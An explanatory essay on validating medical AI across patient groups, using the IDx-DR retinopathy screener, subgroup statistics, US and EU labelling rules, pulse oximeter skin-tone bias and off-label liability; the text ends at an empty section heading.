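# Restricting a medical AI to the populations it was validated on, or offering it to everyone with weaker guarantees

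## What does it mean to validate a medical AI for a population?

A medical AI system is a computer program that has learned from the records or images of past patients to detect a disease or predict its course. Before selling the system, its maker validates it by testing it on a sample of people whose condition doctors have established in some other way. No sample includes everybody, so a system usually reaches clinics with good evidence about some groups of patients and little or none about others, and somebody has to decide which patients may use it.

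The eye-screening program IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, is a convenient example because its testing is well documented. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, the damage diabetes can cause to small blood vessels at the back of the eye. Early treatment often stops the condition getting worse. A clinic worker photographs the patient's eyes, and the program checks that the pictures are usable, detects small haemorrhages and other lesions, and reports whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy. No doctor reads the images. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the program, making it the first diagnostic AI in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to work without a clinician.

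The main evidence was a trial at ten primary-care sites. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes, all aged 22 or older, and compared the program's output with grades from a specialist reading centre. Of the 819 people they could fully analyse, 523 were white, 231 were Black, 12 were Asian and 3 were American Indian or Alaska Native.

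Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use*, which states who the product is for, keeps to the trial's age range. It covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, excludes pregnant patients, and names a single camera model. But children with diabetes get retinopathy too, and many of them miss their eye examinations. *An Integral Part of Management*, an article from Cincinnati Children's, reports that only about half of the hospital's patients with diabetes used to get screened. The hospital has used the product in its paediatric diabetes centre since October 2022. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21, all too young for the label. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an eye examination, compared with 18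 of the 82 whom the clinic referred to an eye specialist.

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, describe three options for a system that works well for some patients and perhaps not for others. Selective deployment means releasing it only for the groups in which it performs well. Universal deployment, which they call "expedited", means releasing it to everyone as long as it works for most. Delayed deployment means releasing it to nobody until it works well for all groups. The adults-only label on IDx-DR in 2018 was an example of selective deployment. Universal deployment would have opened it to anyone with diabetes, and delayed deployment would have kept it off the market until trials in children and pregnant women had finished. All three options depend on knowing how well the system works in each group, which is harder to find out than it sounds.

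### Training data and validation

A program can pick up accidents of its training data (the patients it learns from) along with the signs of disease. This is called overfitting, and it makes the program perform better on those patients than on anyone else. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, measured the effect with data on 20,207 trauma patients. They used samples of different sizes to build models that predict death, 500 times at each size, and tested each model on the same patients it had learned from. They scored the models by the c statistic, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives (0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect). A model built on all the data scored 0.815, while those built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

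Internal validation corrects for this by testing within the original source of patients, for example by holding some of them back or by repeated resampling. External validation uses new patients, from a later period or another place, and measured accuracy is often lower. *Artificial intelligence for pathologic myopia classification based on the META-PM system*, a systematic review of programs for a sight-threatening form of short-sightedness, reported a pooled detection rate of 97% in studies with internal validation only and 93% in externally validated ones, or 3 missed cases in 100 compared with 7. The two sets of studies covered different programs, so some of that gap may have other causes. IDx-DR found 87% of cases in the clinics, after an almost identical version had found 97% in a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the drop partly to a stricter reference standard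 (the independent diagnosis used to judge whether a test result is right) and partly to photographs taken by clinic staff with four hours' training.

The word "validated" is used loosely. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for patients with infections from peritoneal dialysis, counted one as externally validated on a strict definition and three on a more inclusive one. Collins and colleagues think it misleading to call a model validated merely because someone has run a validation study on it. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, would drop the term. Patients and measurements differ between hospitals and change over the years, so a single external study shows only how a model performed in a particular setting at a particular time. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results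 from tens of varied locations would be reassuring, but these still wouldn't guarantee that the model would work at the next hospital.

Their objection is strongest when "validated" describes a model in general. The word has a more modest meaning when it describes a group. A group is validated if somebody has measured the system's performance on enough of its members, at a stated place and time, and found it acceptable. This definition doesn't specify what to measure or how many people are enough.

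### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags. IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 participants with more than mild retinopathy, and its sensitivity was 87.2% in the trial's statistical model. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears. IDx-DR cleared 556 of the 621 participants without more than mild retinopathy, and its specificity was 90.7% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the trial had deliberately recruited.

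A maker can lower the threshold at which the program raises an alarm so that it catches more patients who have the disease, but it will then also flag more who don't. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial systems on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The most sensitive system flagged 98.7% of patients who needed referral and 69.5% of those who did not. Another flagged 84.2% of patients who needed referral and 13.5% of those who did not.

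Both measures also leave out patients who get no answer. In the IDx-DR trial, 33 people had images too poor for the program to judge, and 10 of them had the disease. In total, the investigators could not analyse 73 of the 892 people who completed the trial's procedures. Of those 73, 48% had clouded or ungradable lenses, compared with 10% of the people they could analyse. The trial's main results therefore include few patients with cataracts.

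A patient with a test result wants to know how likely it is to be right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and the negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not. Both depend on prevalence, the proportion of the group that has the disease. The table applies IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87.2% and specificity of 90.7% to 1,000 people at four levels of prevalence.

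| Prevalence | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 209 | 71 | 31 | 75% | 95.7% |
| 10% | 87 | 84 | 13 | 51% | 98.5% |
| 5% | 44 | 88 | 6 | 33% | 99.3% |
| 1% | 9 | 92 | 1 | 9% | 99.9% |

The prevalence in the top row is close to that in the trial's population. Wolf and colleagues give a prevalence of about 4% to 15% in young people with diabetes. Even if the program read children's eyes as well as adults', a positive result would be much less likely to be correct at that prevalence. Their earlier study of young patients found a similar sensitivity, 85.7%, but a lower specificity, 79.3%. At 5% prevalence, the positive predictive value would be 33% with the accuracy found in adults, but is 18% with these figures.

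The table uses the same sensitivity in every row, which is a simplification. Rudnicka and colleagues found that the eight systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of the most advanced retinopathy, but between 79.5% and 98.3% of mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of vision. Three quarters of the patients needing referral had the milder form. The same program would have a higher sensitivity in a population screened later, when more of the cases are advanced.

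Calibration also matters for systems that give a probability instead of a yes or no. Among patients given a 10% risk, about 10% should turn out to have the disease. A system can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues cite EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, which was tested on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland. Its c statistic, which measures how well it ranks patients, showed no systematic decline between 2001 and 2011. But by the end of that period it predicted an average mortality of 7.6%, when actual mortality was 2.8%. If doctors use a fixed level of risk to decide whom to treat, an error that large means they will wrongly treat, or refuse to treat, many patients.

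### What a test result can guarantee

The 87.2% figure comes from 198 people, and another 198 would have given a slightly different one. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repeated trials, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. For IDx-DR's sensitivity, the range was 81.8% to 91.2%. The lower end is the closest the trial comes to a guarantee, and it is below the 85% target the investigators had set in advance, although the estimate itself was above it. The interval accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for differences between those people and other patients.

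The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of diseased patients, since healthy people contribute nothing to an estimate of sensitivity. The usual approximation for the number needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity and d the margin of error on either side. For a sensitivity near 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this comes to 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or about 139 diseased patients. That falls inside the rule of thumb in Van Calster and colleagues, who ask for at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

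Finding 139 diseased patients in a screening clinic requires examining about 2,780 people if the prevalence is 5%, and about 13,900 if it is 1%. Real study plans also include many more patients than cases. *Development of a multicentre cohort study*, a protocol for research on scans for bone and joint infection in children, calls for the records of 6,000 children with a suspected infection, of whom the investigators expect 7.4% to have one. They expect 351 infected children to have had an MRI scan, enough to estimate the sensitivity of MRI to within 2.9 percentage points.

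Specificity is much easier to estimate precisely. The IDx-DR trial had 621 healthy participants, enough to estimate specificity to within about two percentage points, compared with nearly five for sensitivity. In a group with little disease, a clinic will learn how often a system raises false alarms long before it learns how often the system misses a case.

A perfect score in a small sample is especially easy to overinterpret. Suppose a program misses none of 30 diseased patients. If its true miss rate were 10%, this would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9 to the power 30), so the result only just rules that rate out. As a rule of thumb, zero misses in n cases is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 3/n. A retina specialist who reviewed the images from the trial by Wolf and colleagues estimated that the trial's program had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. Since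 the program flagged 25 of the 81 patients, these estimates suggest that about ten had the disease. Detecting all ten is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true sensitivity as low as 69%.

### Validated, underperforming and unmeasured groups

Once we have these intervals, we can identify the groups a system is validated for. The remaining groups are either underperforming, meaning that the system was tested and performed worse than in other groups, or unmeasured, meaning that there is too little test data to tell how well it performs.

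The London comparison is large enough to contain clear cases of the first two kinds. In gradable images, one system, EyeArt, caught about 98% of white, Black and south Asian patients who needed referral, with intervals less than a point wide. Another, MONA, caught 90.2% among people under 30 and 76.2% among people of 75 or over, where the interval ran from 74.7% to 77.7%. Nobody needs more data to conclude that this system, at this setting, is weaker in the old. (Human graders also did worse with older eyes.)

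The IDx-DR trial included only 12 Asian adults, too few to measure the system's sensitivity for them. At the trial's overall rate of disease, about three of them would have had retinopathy, and detecting all three would be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on sensitivity, and Wolf and colleagues later cited the trial as evidence of a lack of racial and ethnic bias, but the trial could hardly have detected a difference for Asian patients. About 56 Black participants would have had retinopathy at the same rate, and even for them the margin of error on sensitivity is about nine percentage points either way.

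The size of an estimate doesn't show whether a medical AI has been validated for a group. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder*, a review of diagnostic programs, gives a pooled sensitivity of 91.1% in 21 studies of children and 95.3% in four studies of adults or mixed ages. The second estimate is higher, but its interval runs from 55.6% to 99.7%, much wider than the children's interval of 86.5% to 94.2%.

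Vandersluis and Savulescu's definition covers withholding a system from patients for whom developers expect it to perform "poorly (or unpredictably)", but poor and unpredictable performance call for different decisions. When performance is known to be worse, a clinic can weigh the benefits against the harms. At 5% prevalence, the figures for young patients imply between four and five unnecessary referrals for each true case IDx-DR finds, and a doctor can judge whether that is acceptable for screening a child who would otherwise go unscreened. The developer also has a specific problem to fix, by moving the threshold or adding training data.

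When a system's performance for a group is unknown, its benefits and harms for that group can't be weighed, and the most useful step is usually to measure its performance. Gallifant, Bitterman and colleagues, in *Ethical debates amidst flawed healthcare artificial intelligence metrics*, recommend silent evaluation, in which a system runs in the background of ordinary care and nobody acts on its output. This can show how well the system works for an unmeasured group without exposing any patient to a wrong result. For a group already known to get worse results, it would mostly confirm the problem. Withholding a system from an unmeasured group also cuts off the data that ordinary use might have supplied, so its performance for that group can stay unknown indefinitely.

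Evidence from similar systems can suggest how a medical AI will perform in a population where it hasn't been measured. The London study found no systematic differences by ethnicity in how any of its eight systems performed on the more serious grades of retinopathy, which is some reason to expect IDx-DR to work in Asian eyes. This evidence is indirect because Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, was one of the 25 vendors invited but not one of the eight that took part. It is still better than the evidence for dark skin in dermatology, where the published test set behind Google's DermAssist app had one sample of the darkest skin type out of 4,146.

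Gallifant and colleagues also have doubts about the validated groups. In their view, it is premature to claim that a system is effective for a subgroup until it has improved outcomes for real patients, even if it did well on a benchmark. This standard applies equally to the well-represented majority, and most systems do not meet it for any group.

### Why no system is validated for every group

A medical AI can perform well for each age group, sex, ethnicity and clinic camera separately and still perform badly for patients with a particular combination of these attributes. Suppose a system has a sensitivity of 100% in young women and old men but 80% in old women and young men. If the four groups are the same size, its sensitivity is 90% in women, in men, in the young and in the old, so a report that covers age and sex separately will not show the difference. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024),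 in *Generalization*, warn that the patients on whom a model fails may not match categories such as age, sex or ethnicity, and are often found where these categories intersect. They add that the output may give no sign of such failures.

Checking every combination requires many patients. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three scanners make 120 cells. At 139 diseased patients per cell, that is 16,680 diseased patients, which means screening about 334,000 people at a prevalence of 5% and nearly 1.7 million at 1%. These totals assume that the cells are equal in size. If one combination makes up a thousandth of a clinic's patients, the clinic would have to enrol about 2.8 million consecutive patients to find 139 with the disease in that cell at 5% prevalence. And with 120 separate 95% confidence intervals, about six will miss the true value by chance alone, so the AI will appear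 to perform better or worse in some groups than it really does.

Actual studies fall far short of this. *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization* split its X-rays by body part and planned 1,000 images for each, 15,000 in all. At a fracture rate of about 15%, that gives about 150 fractures per body part, and the investigators expected enough statistical power only for the most commonly broken bones. Rudnicka and colleagues calculated that they needed 200,000 visits to measure detection of the most severe retinopathy with equal precision in three ethnic groups, even without subdividing those groups. About 1% of the visits involved disease that severe.

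*Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) covers 16 studies that tried to reduce bias in medical AI. In one of the most thorough, Barda and colleagues adjusted two risk calculators, one for heart disease and one for fractures, using the records of more than a million people for each. They defined subgroups by combining age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history, and kept only those with at least 5,000 people. If 1% of people have the outcome, a subgroup of 5,000 has 50 cases. Even this study had no external validation, and only four of the 16 clearly did.

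Fitting one statistical model to all the patients and estimating the effect of each attribute requires fewer patients than testing each subgroup separately. Abràmoff and colleagues did this when they tested for effects of age, sex and race together. The method assumes that the effects combine in a regular way, so that what holds for women and what holds for the old also holds for old women. That assumption is often reasonable, but it fails in the example of the four groups above.

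If we keep dividing a population into smaller groups, we always reach one that nobody has tested, and eventually a group of one person. A rule that limits a system to its validated groups therefore depends on first choosing which divisions count. The IDx-DR label divides patients by age and pregnancy but not by ethnicity, although the trial had 12 Asian participants, too few to support almost any conclusion about them at the usual standard.

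## What does an intended-use statement restrict?

The maker writes the label, so it is the first to choose which population divisions count. A US label contains two statements of purpose. The intended use is the device's general function, which for IDx-DR is detecting diabetic retinopathy in photographs of the eye. The indications for use name the condition and the patients, so any population limit appears there. IDx-DR's indications cover "adults diagnosed with diabetes who have not been previously diagnosed with diabetic retinopathy".

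Both statements limit the company to marketing the device for the purposes and patients they describe, but a doctor may generally use an authorised device on a patient outside its label.

### How a US label gets its limits

Federal regulations tie intended use to the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labelling. eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) lists advertising, a sales representative's remarks, the product's design and the way the company distributes it as possible evidence of that intent. A company that labels a program for adults but advertises it for children may therefore have given it a second, unauthorised intended use. But a company doesn't create a new intended use just by knowing that doctors use its device on other patients.

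Most medical AI reaches the US market through the 510(k) process. The maker has to show that its product has the same intended use as a predicate, a similar device already legally on sale, and is as safe and effective. If the technology differs, the difference must not raise new kinds of safety questions. The FDA generally has to judge the intended use from the labelling the maker proposes, but it can require a warning on the label if it thinks people are likely to use the device for something else and that this could cause harm.

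IDx-DR had no predicate, because no earlier program did the same job without a doctor. It went through a separate route called De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and later products could then use it as a predicate. EyeArt, one of the systems in the London comparison, did so in 2020. Its indications cover adults with no earlier diagnosis of more than mild retinopathy, so EyeArt's label includes patients already known to have mild disease, while the label IDx-DR received excludes them. The FDA can accept such a difference in indications and still treat the intended use as the same.

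The maker doesn't need separate proof for every group the indications cover. The FDA's long-standing *Device Labeling Guidance* describes the target population as one where there is valid scientific evidence that the device gives clinically significant results, without unreasonable risk, in "a significant portion" of the population. That standard helps explain how a trial with 12 Asian participants could support a label that includes every Asian adult with diabetes.

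Widening the population later is harder because it can require a new submission to the FDA. The regulation reproduced by MedDeviceGuide requires one for a "major change or modification in the intended use", unless the change follows a plan the FDA has already cleared. The FDA's guidance on modified devices treats a new patient population as one sign that a maker needs to submit again. To change "22 years" to "8 years" on its label, Digital Diagnostics would normally have to return to the agency with data on children.

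### Intended purpose in the UK and EU

UK and EU law use a single term, intended purpose, where US law uses two. The UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, summarises the UK definition in *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report on a February 2026 meeting. The intended purpose is the manufacturer's official claims about what the device does, who will use it, in what clinical context, and how its results should influence decisions. Those claims can come from the label, the instructions or promotional material. EU law also includes what the manufacturer specifies in its clinical evaluation, the file of evidence behind the device, and requires the technical documents to name the intended patient population.

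The intended purpose also determines the device's risk class, and therefore how much outside scrutiny it gets. Manufacturers can declare on their own that a device in the lowest class complies with the law, but devices in higher classes need an assessment by an approved private body, called a notified body in the EU. The MHRA notes that a substantial change to the intended purpose may move the device to another class or require a new assessment.

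European manufacturers can use clinical evidence from an equivalent device, but the EU explicitly requires that device to have been used in a similar population, including in age, anatomy and physiology. A company could not use a rival's adult trial to support a claim about children. The US comparison between devices is looser on this point, because it starts with the intended use and leaves the FDA to decide whether a difference in patients matters.

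### The evidence regulators ask for

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the FDA advises makers to test on data that represent the intended population in age, sex, race, ethnicity and severity of disease, and that come from a representative range of equipment and clinics. A single test site is generally not enough, and the agency suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. These should usually be different from the sites that supplied the training data. A maker that relies on data from foreign patients should explain how those patients and their medical care compare with those in the US.

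The agency also recommends that labels give performance for important subgroups, with a confidence interval for every estimate. If users can change the alarm threshold, the maker should report subgroup results at each setting. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, makers should specify the subgroup analysis in advance, which makes it harder to report only favorable comparisons.

These intervals would make unmeasured groups much easier to spot. Even if IDx-DR had scored perfectly on Asian adults in the trial, its label would have shown an interval from 29% to 100% for them. But the recommendations on test data and labelling set no minimum number of patients per group. A maker without data on race or age can also explain why the data is missing and justify going ahead without it.

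The guidance was still a draft 21 months later. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA made finalising it a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had placed it in the second tier the year before. Even the final version will contain recommendations, which don't bind makers as a regulation would.

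Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used to train and test high-risk systems, which include medical AI that needs an outside assessment. These requirements don't yet apply to medical devices. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system is meant to be used. Article 10(4) also requires the data to reflect the "specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of intended use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires. For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes in rural hospitals with old scanners could not rely only on images from new scanners at a university hospital.

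This duty depends on the intended purpose the manufacturer declares. If the manufacturer limits it to adults in large hospitals, it doesn't need data on children or rural clinics. The Act therefore requires more data for a broader claim, but it doesn't oblige manufacturers to make one.

Article 10 was due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force by late July 2026 postponed many of the Act's high-risk obligations. The law firm Cooley lists medical devices among the products whose deadline moved to 2 August 2028, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same date for AI built into regulated products. Orrick adds that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help with subgroup testing, because a company can't compare ethnic groups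 without knowing its patients' ethnicity.

### What public summaries disclose

A hospital checking whether a system suits its patients will usually start with the system's public authorisation summary. *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) covers the summaries of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023. The table shows how many summaries included each kind of information.

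| Information in the summary | Devices | Share of 692 |
|---|---|---|
| Indications for use | 678 | 98.0% |
| A performance study before authorisation | 487 | 70.4% |
| Number of people studied | 257 | 37.1% |
| Any demographic information on the test data | 153 | 22.1% |
| Age | 134 | 19.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 25 | 3.6% |
| Socioeconomic status | 6 | 0.9% |

Almost every summary states what the device is for, but fewer than 4% report race or ethnicity. The share reporting it for the test patients may be even lower, because Muralidharan and colleagues also counted summaries that reported it only for intended users. Only 13 summaries linked to a scientific publication.

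An earlier review, *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021), found similar gaps among 130 devices that the FDA authorised from 2015 to 2020. For 72% of them, the public documents did not report whether the maker had tested the device at more than one site. Only 17 devices had documents that reported any consideration of performance in demographic subgroups. Subgroup performance is more useful to report than a list of participants by race, because the list can reveal that a group is unmeasured but can't show whether the system works less well for a group that the maker did measure.

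Neither review shows that companies skipped the testing. Companies send the FDA far more than it publishes, and some of the missing breakdowns may be in confidential files. Either way, a hospital can't tell which of its patients belong to a validated group. European buyers often have less information, since EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and devices in the highest risk class.

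### Who bears the cost of a narrow or broad label

A narrow label is cheaper to support. To add children to IDx-DR's indications and estimate its sensitivity in them to within five percentage points, Digital Diagnostics might have to examine about 2,780 children, three times as many people as it enrolled in the original trial. The added market would be small, since people under 20 make up only about 1% of Americans with diagnosed diabetes. Consistent with these incentives, Muralidharan and colleagues found that only 69 of the 692 devices were authorised for use in children, and only four of those were exclusively for children.

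The excluded patients lose the most. Some go without the system, and others depend on a clinician who is willing to use it off-label. Excluded patients can also end up with no screening at all, as happened to most of the young patients whom the clinic referred to a specialist in the trial by Wolf and colleagues. A clinician who uses the system off-label takes on more of the responsibility if the result is wrong. The company is less exposed because it never claimed that the device worked for those patients. It can even profit from off-label sales that it knows about, provided it doesn't promote that use.

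Broad labels widen the market and can require little extra data, since indications that don't mention a group normally include it. Digital Diagnostics had to exclude children explicitly or study them, but it could include Asian adults with very little data on them. Age and pregnancy are familiar boundaries in medical regulation, and companies expect questions about them. A boundary based on race would offend many patients and shrink the market, so a company has little reason to propose one.

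When a broad label covers a group for which nobody has measured the AI's performance, the risk falls on that group's members, who may get worse results without knowing it, and on the doctors who rely on those results. The company may be liable later, but only if somebody measures the difference and connects it to an injury, which may take a long time. MedTech Dive reported in its coverage of the FDA's draft guidance that devices cleared through the 510(k) process typically don't need a plan for monitoring performance after they go on sale.

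Companies also have a reason to state a limit but let the software run on anyone. Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted manufacturers to build in technical barriers against use outside the intended purpose, because they thought disclaimers gave too little protection. But they recognised that strong barriers could make a product less attractive and send users to general-purpose AI without such restrictions.

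Requiring results for each major group would change these incentives, because a company could no longer include a group for free by not mentioning it on the label. It would have to pay for the data or publish an interval wide enough to put buyers off. Some companies might respond by excluding the group, so the rule would work best where exclusion also costs them money.

### The pulse oximeter

The pulse oximeter, though not an AI system, shows what can happen when a broad label covers a group that makers have barely measured. It clips onto a finger, shines red and infrared light through it, and estimates the blood's oxygen level from how much of each gets through. Skin pigment also absorbs some of the light. Makers calibrate the device by comparing its readings with blood samples from volunteers, so its accuracy in a patient depends partly on who those volunteers were. Hospitals use oximeters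 on patients of every skin colour, and the labels usually don't exclude patients with dark skin.

The FDA's 2013 guidance recommended testing an oximeter on at least ten healthy people. At least two of them, or 15% of the sample if that was more, should have dark skin. Two people are far too few to measure performance in a group. The guidance also judged accuracy mainly by a pooled figure, the root-mean-square error:

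A_rms = √(Σ(reading − true value)² / n)

For an ordinary finger clip, the limit was 3 percentage points. Suppose eight light-skinned volunteers have an error of 2 points by this measure, two dark-skinned volunteers have an error of 4, and each person supplies the same number of readings. The pooled error is √((8 × 2² + 2 × 4²)/10), or about 2.5. The device passes, although it would fail a test on dark-skinned people alone. The formula also weights readings that are too high and too low equally, although one that is too high is more dangerous because it can hide a lack of oxygen.

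Jubran and Tobin reported in 1990 that, among patients on ventilators, large oximeter errors were more common in Black patients than in white patients. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) drew wide attention to the problem during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors were using oximeter readings to decide who needed oxygen or a hospital bed. Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. For readings of 92% to 96%, which most doctors would find acceptable, they counted how often the blood sample showed a saturation below 88%, which is dangerously low.

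At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 11.7% of the readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In a second dataset, from intensive care units at 178 hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients. The study relied on the race in hospital records, didn't measure skin colour, and included only patients ill enough to need blood samples, so the exact ratio is uncertain for other patients. But a similar gap in two separate datasets is strong evidence that the problem was real.

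The FDA responded with new draft guidance in January 2025, acknowledging in its announcement that current evidence suggests "some accuracy differences" between people with lighter and darker skin. The guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends changes to both testing and labelling. Makers would test on at least 150 people instead of ten, with at least a quarter of them in the darkest range of skin tones. A device that performs comparably across skin tones should carry a prominent statement of that fact, as MedTech Dive reported. Makers of existing oximeters could submit new data, which the FDA intends to review within 30 days, and the agency proposed publishing a list of the devices that pass, according to Undark (2025).

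The FDA's draft would keep the broad label on older oximeters rather than restrict them to light-skinned patients, and would give buyers a way to identify the devices with better evidence. Black patients would keep access to a basic monitor, but getting a better one would depend on hospitals replacing their existing equipment. Some pressure for warnings has come from outside the agency. Roots, a community health organisation in California that had sued oximeter companies, announced that Medtronic would give the state's hospitals labels and brochures about possible errors on darker skin, according to Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*.

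The draft has moved slowly. The FDA listed it among documents "under construction" for fiscal 2026. In October 2026, nearly six years after the study by Sjoding and colleagues, the agency placed finalising it among its second-tier priorities for the following year, according to Taylor. The 2013 guidance remains in place because the draft will replace it only "when final", in the FDA's words.

Some manufacturers have gone ahead without waiting. Medtronic has announced FDA clearance for a new processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an A_rms of 1.6% for a Philips sensor "across diverse skin tones". That is well within the old limit of 3%, but a hospital would need a separate figure for dark skin, and the direction of the errors, to know whether the accuracy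 gap between skin tones has closed.

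## What happens when a device is used on people its label leaves out?

IDx-DR is labeled for patients aged 22 and older. A US doctor can legally use it to screen a 12-year-old, but may have to defend that choice in court if the result is wrong.

### Why the label doesn't bind the doctor

The FDA regulates medical products, while the states license doctors and regulate how they practise. Congress put this division into device law in 1997. *Practice of medicine* in the U.S. Code (2024) prevents the FDA from interfering when a practitioner uses "any legally marketed device" on a patient for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. The FDA keeps its existing powers over sale, distribution and labelling, and the existing limits on promoting unapproved uses still apply.

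The FDA has lost a case over this rule. It had banned electrical stimulation devices only for treating aggressive or self-injurious behaviour, which is how the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center used them. The D.C. Circuit (2021), a federal appeals court, struck down the ban, ruling that forbidding one use of a device regulates the practice of medicine. In December 2022 Congress amended the law to let the FDA ban a device for a particular use. The agency must still show an unreasonable and substantial risk, which would be hard for a use that nobody has studied.

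Companies have less freedom than doctors, because the FDA can treat promotion of an off-label use as evidence that the company has mislabelled its product. Under the FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025), Digital Diagnostics could still send a paediatrician the trial by Wolf and colleagues. The company should say that the FDA has not authorised the program for patients under 22, enclose the current label, and disclose any authors it employed or paid. The FDA wouldn't treat sharing the paper this way as enough on its own to show a new intended use. This guidance is non-binding, and the FDA describes it as "not for current implementation" until the White House budget office has reviewed its paperwork requirements.

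### Who is liable when the result is wrong

Off-label use isn't negligent in itself. Davis (2024), in *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, explains that a US doctor who goes outside the label must stay informed about the product and have sound scientific reasons for the choice. If something goes wrong, the patient may sue for negligence or for lack of informed consent. It is less clear whether the doctor must tell the patient that the use is off-label. Davis cites a 2021 article reporting that no US appeals court had required it.

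A doctor might also face a claim for leaving a device unused. Physicians Practice (2026) raises the question of whether it could become negligent to miss a diagnosis that widely available technology would have caught. A clinic might have trouble defending its caution if it owned the right camera but never offered the test to a teenager who later lost her sight.

Official advice in Great Britain is stricter. The MHRA's *Off-label use of a medical device* says that clinicians who use a device off-label without the manufacturer's approval do so at their own risk, and that they or their employer could have to pay damages. If no suitable device exists, clinicians should document a risk assessment, take precautions, and review the assessment periodically. They must also tell the patient and record the off-label use in the notes. The MHRA's *Off-label or unlicensed use of medicines* is more flexible.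 It asks prescribers to give as much information as patients want and to explain their reasons when there is little evidence.

The manufacturer can be liable if it fails to pass on a warning. Davis describes *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 case about a surgical robot. The manual warned against using the robot for prostate removal in obese patients, but a surgeon used it on an obese man, who suffered serious complications and died four years later. The Washington State Supreme Court ruled that the company had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

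### Unstudied and contraindicated uses

The robot's manual identified a group of patients who faced a known danger. Such a use is contraindicated, meaning there is evidence or a strong medical reason to think the risk outweighs the benefit. In an unstudied use, nobody knows how the risk and benefit compare. Aycock, who works for a device company, argues in *The Risk of Using a Device Off-Label Versus Contraindicated* that doctors and companies often confuse the two. Aycock's example is Doppler probes, which measure blood flow with ultrasound. Some makers warn against using their probes inside a surgical wound because of the risk of infection, while others sell probes that the FDA has cleared for surgery.

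IDx-DR's label leaves out children and pregnant patients for different reasons. The trial enrolled only adults, so the program's accuracy in children wasn't tested. Pregnant patients are excluded because retinopathy can worsen very quickly during pregnancy, as the FDA explained when it authorised the program in 2018. A clear result comes with advice to return in 12 months, so even a correct result could falsely reassure a pregnant woman. More accuracy data could justify extending the label to children, but wouldn't remove this risk for pregnant patients.

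The practice-of-medicine rule makes no exception for contraindicated uses. Whether a use is contraindicated or only unstudied matters more in a negligence case, where a doctor who ignored a specific warning has a weaker defence than one who acted on limited evidence. Using a system on a group for which it works less well may be neither. If a system is known to work less well in children, that use has been studied, but it is contraindicated only if children would be better off without the system. A doctor can't tell from an age limit alone whether the maker tested the system on children and got poor results or never tested it on them.

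### The precedent of children's medicines

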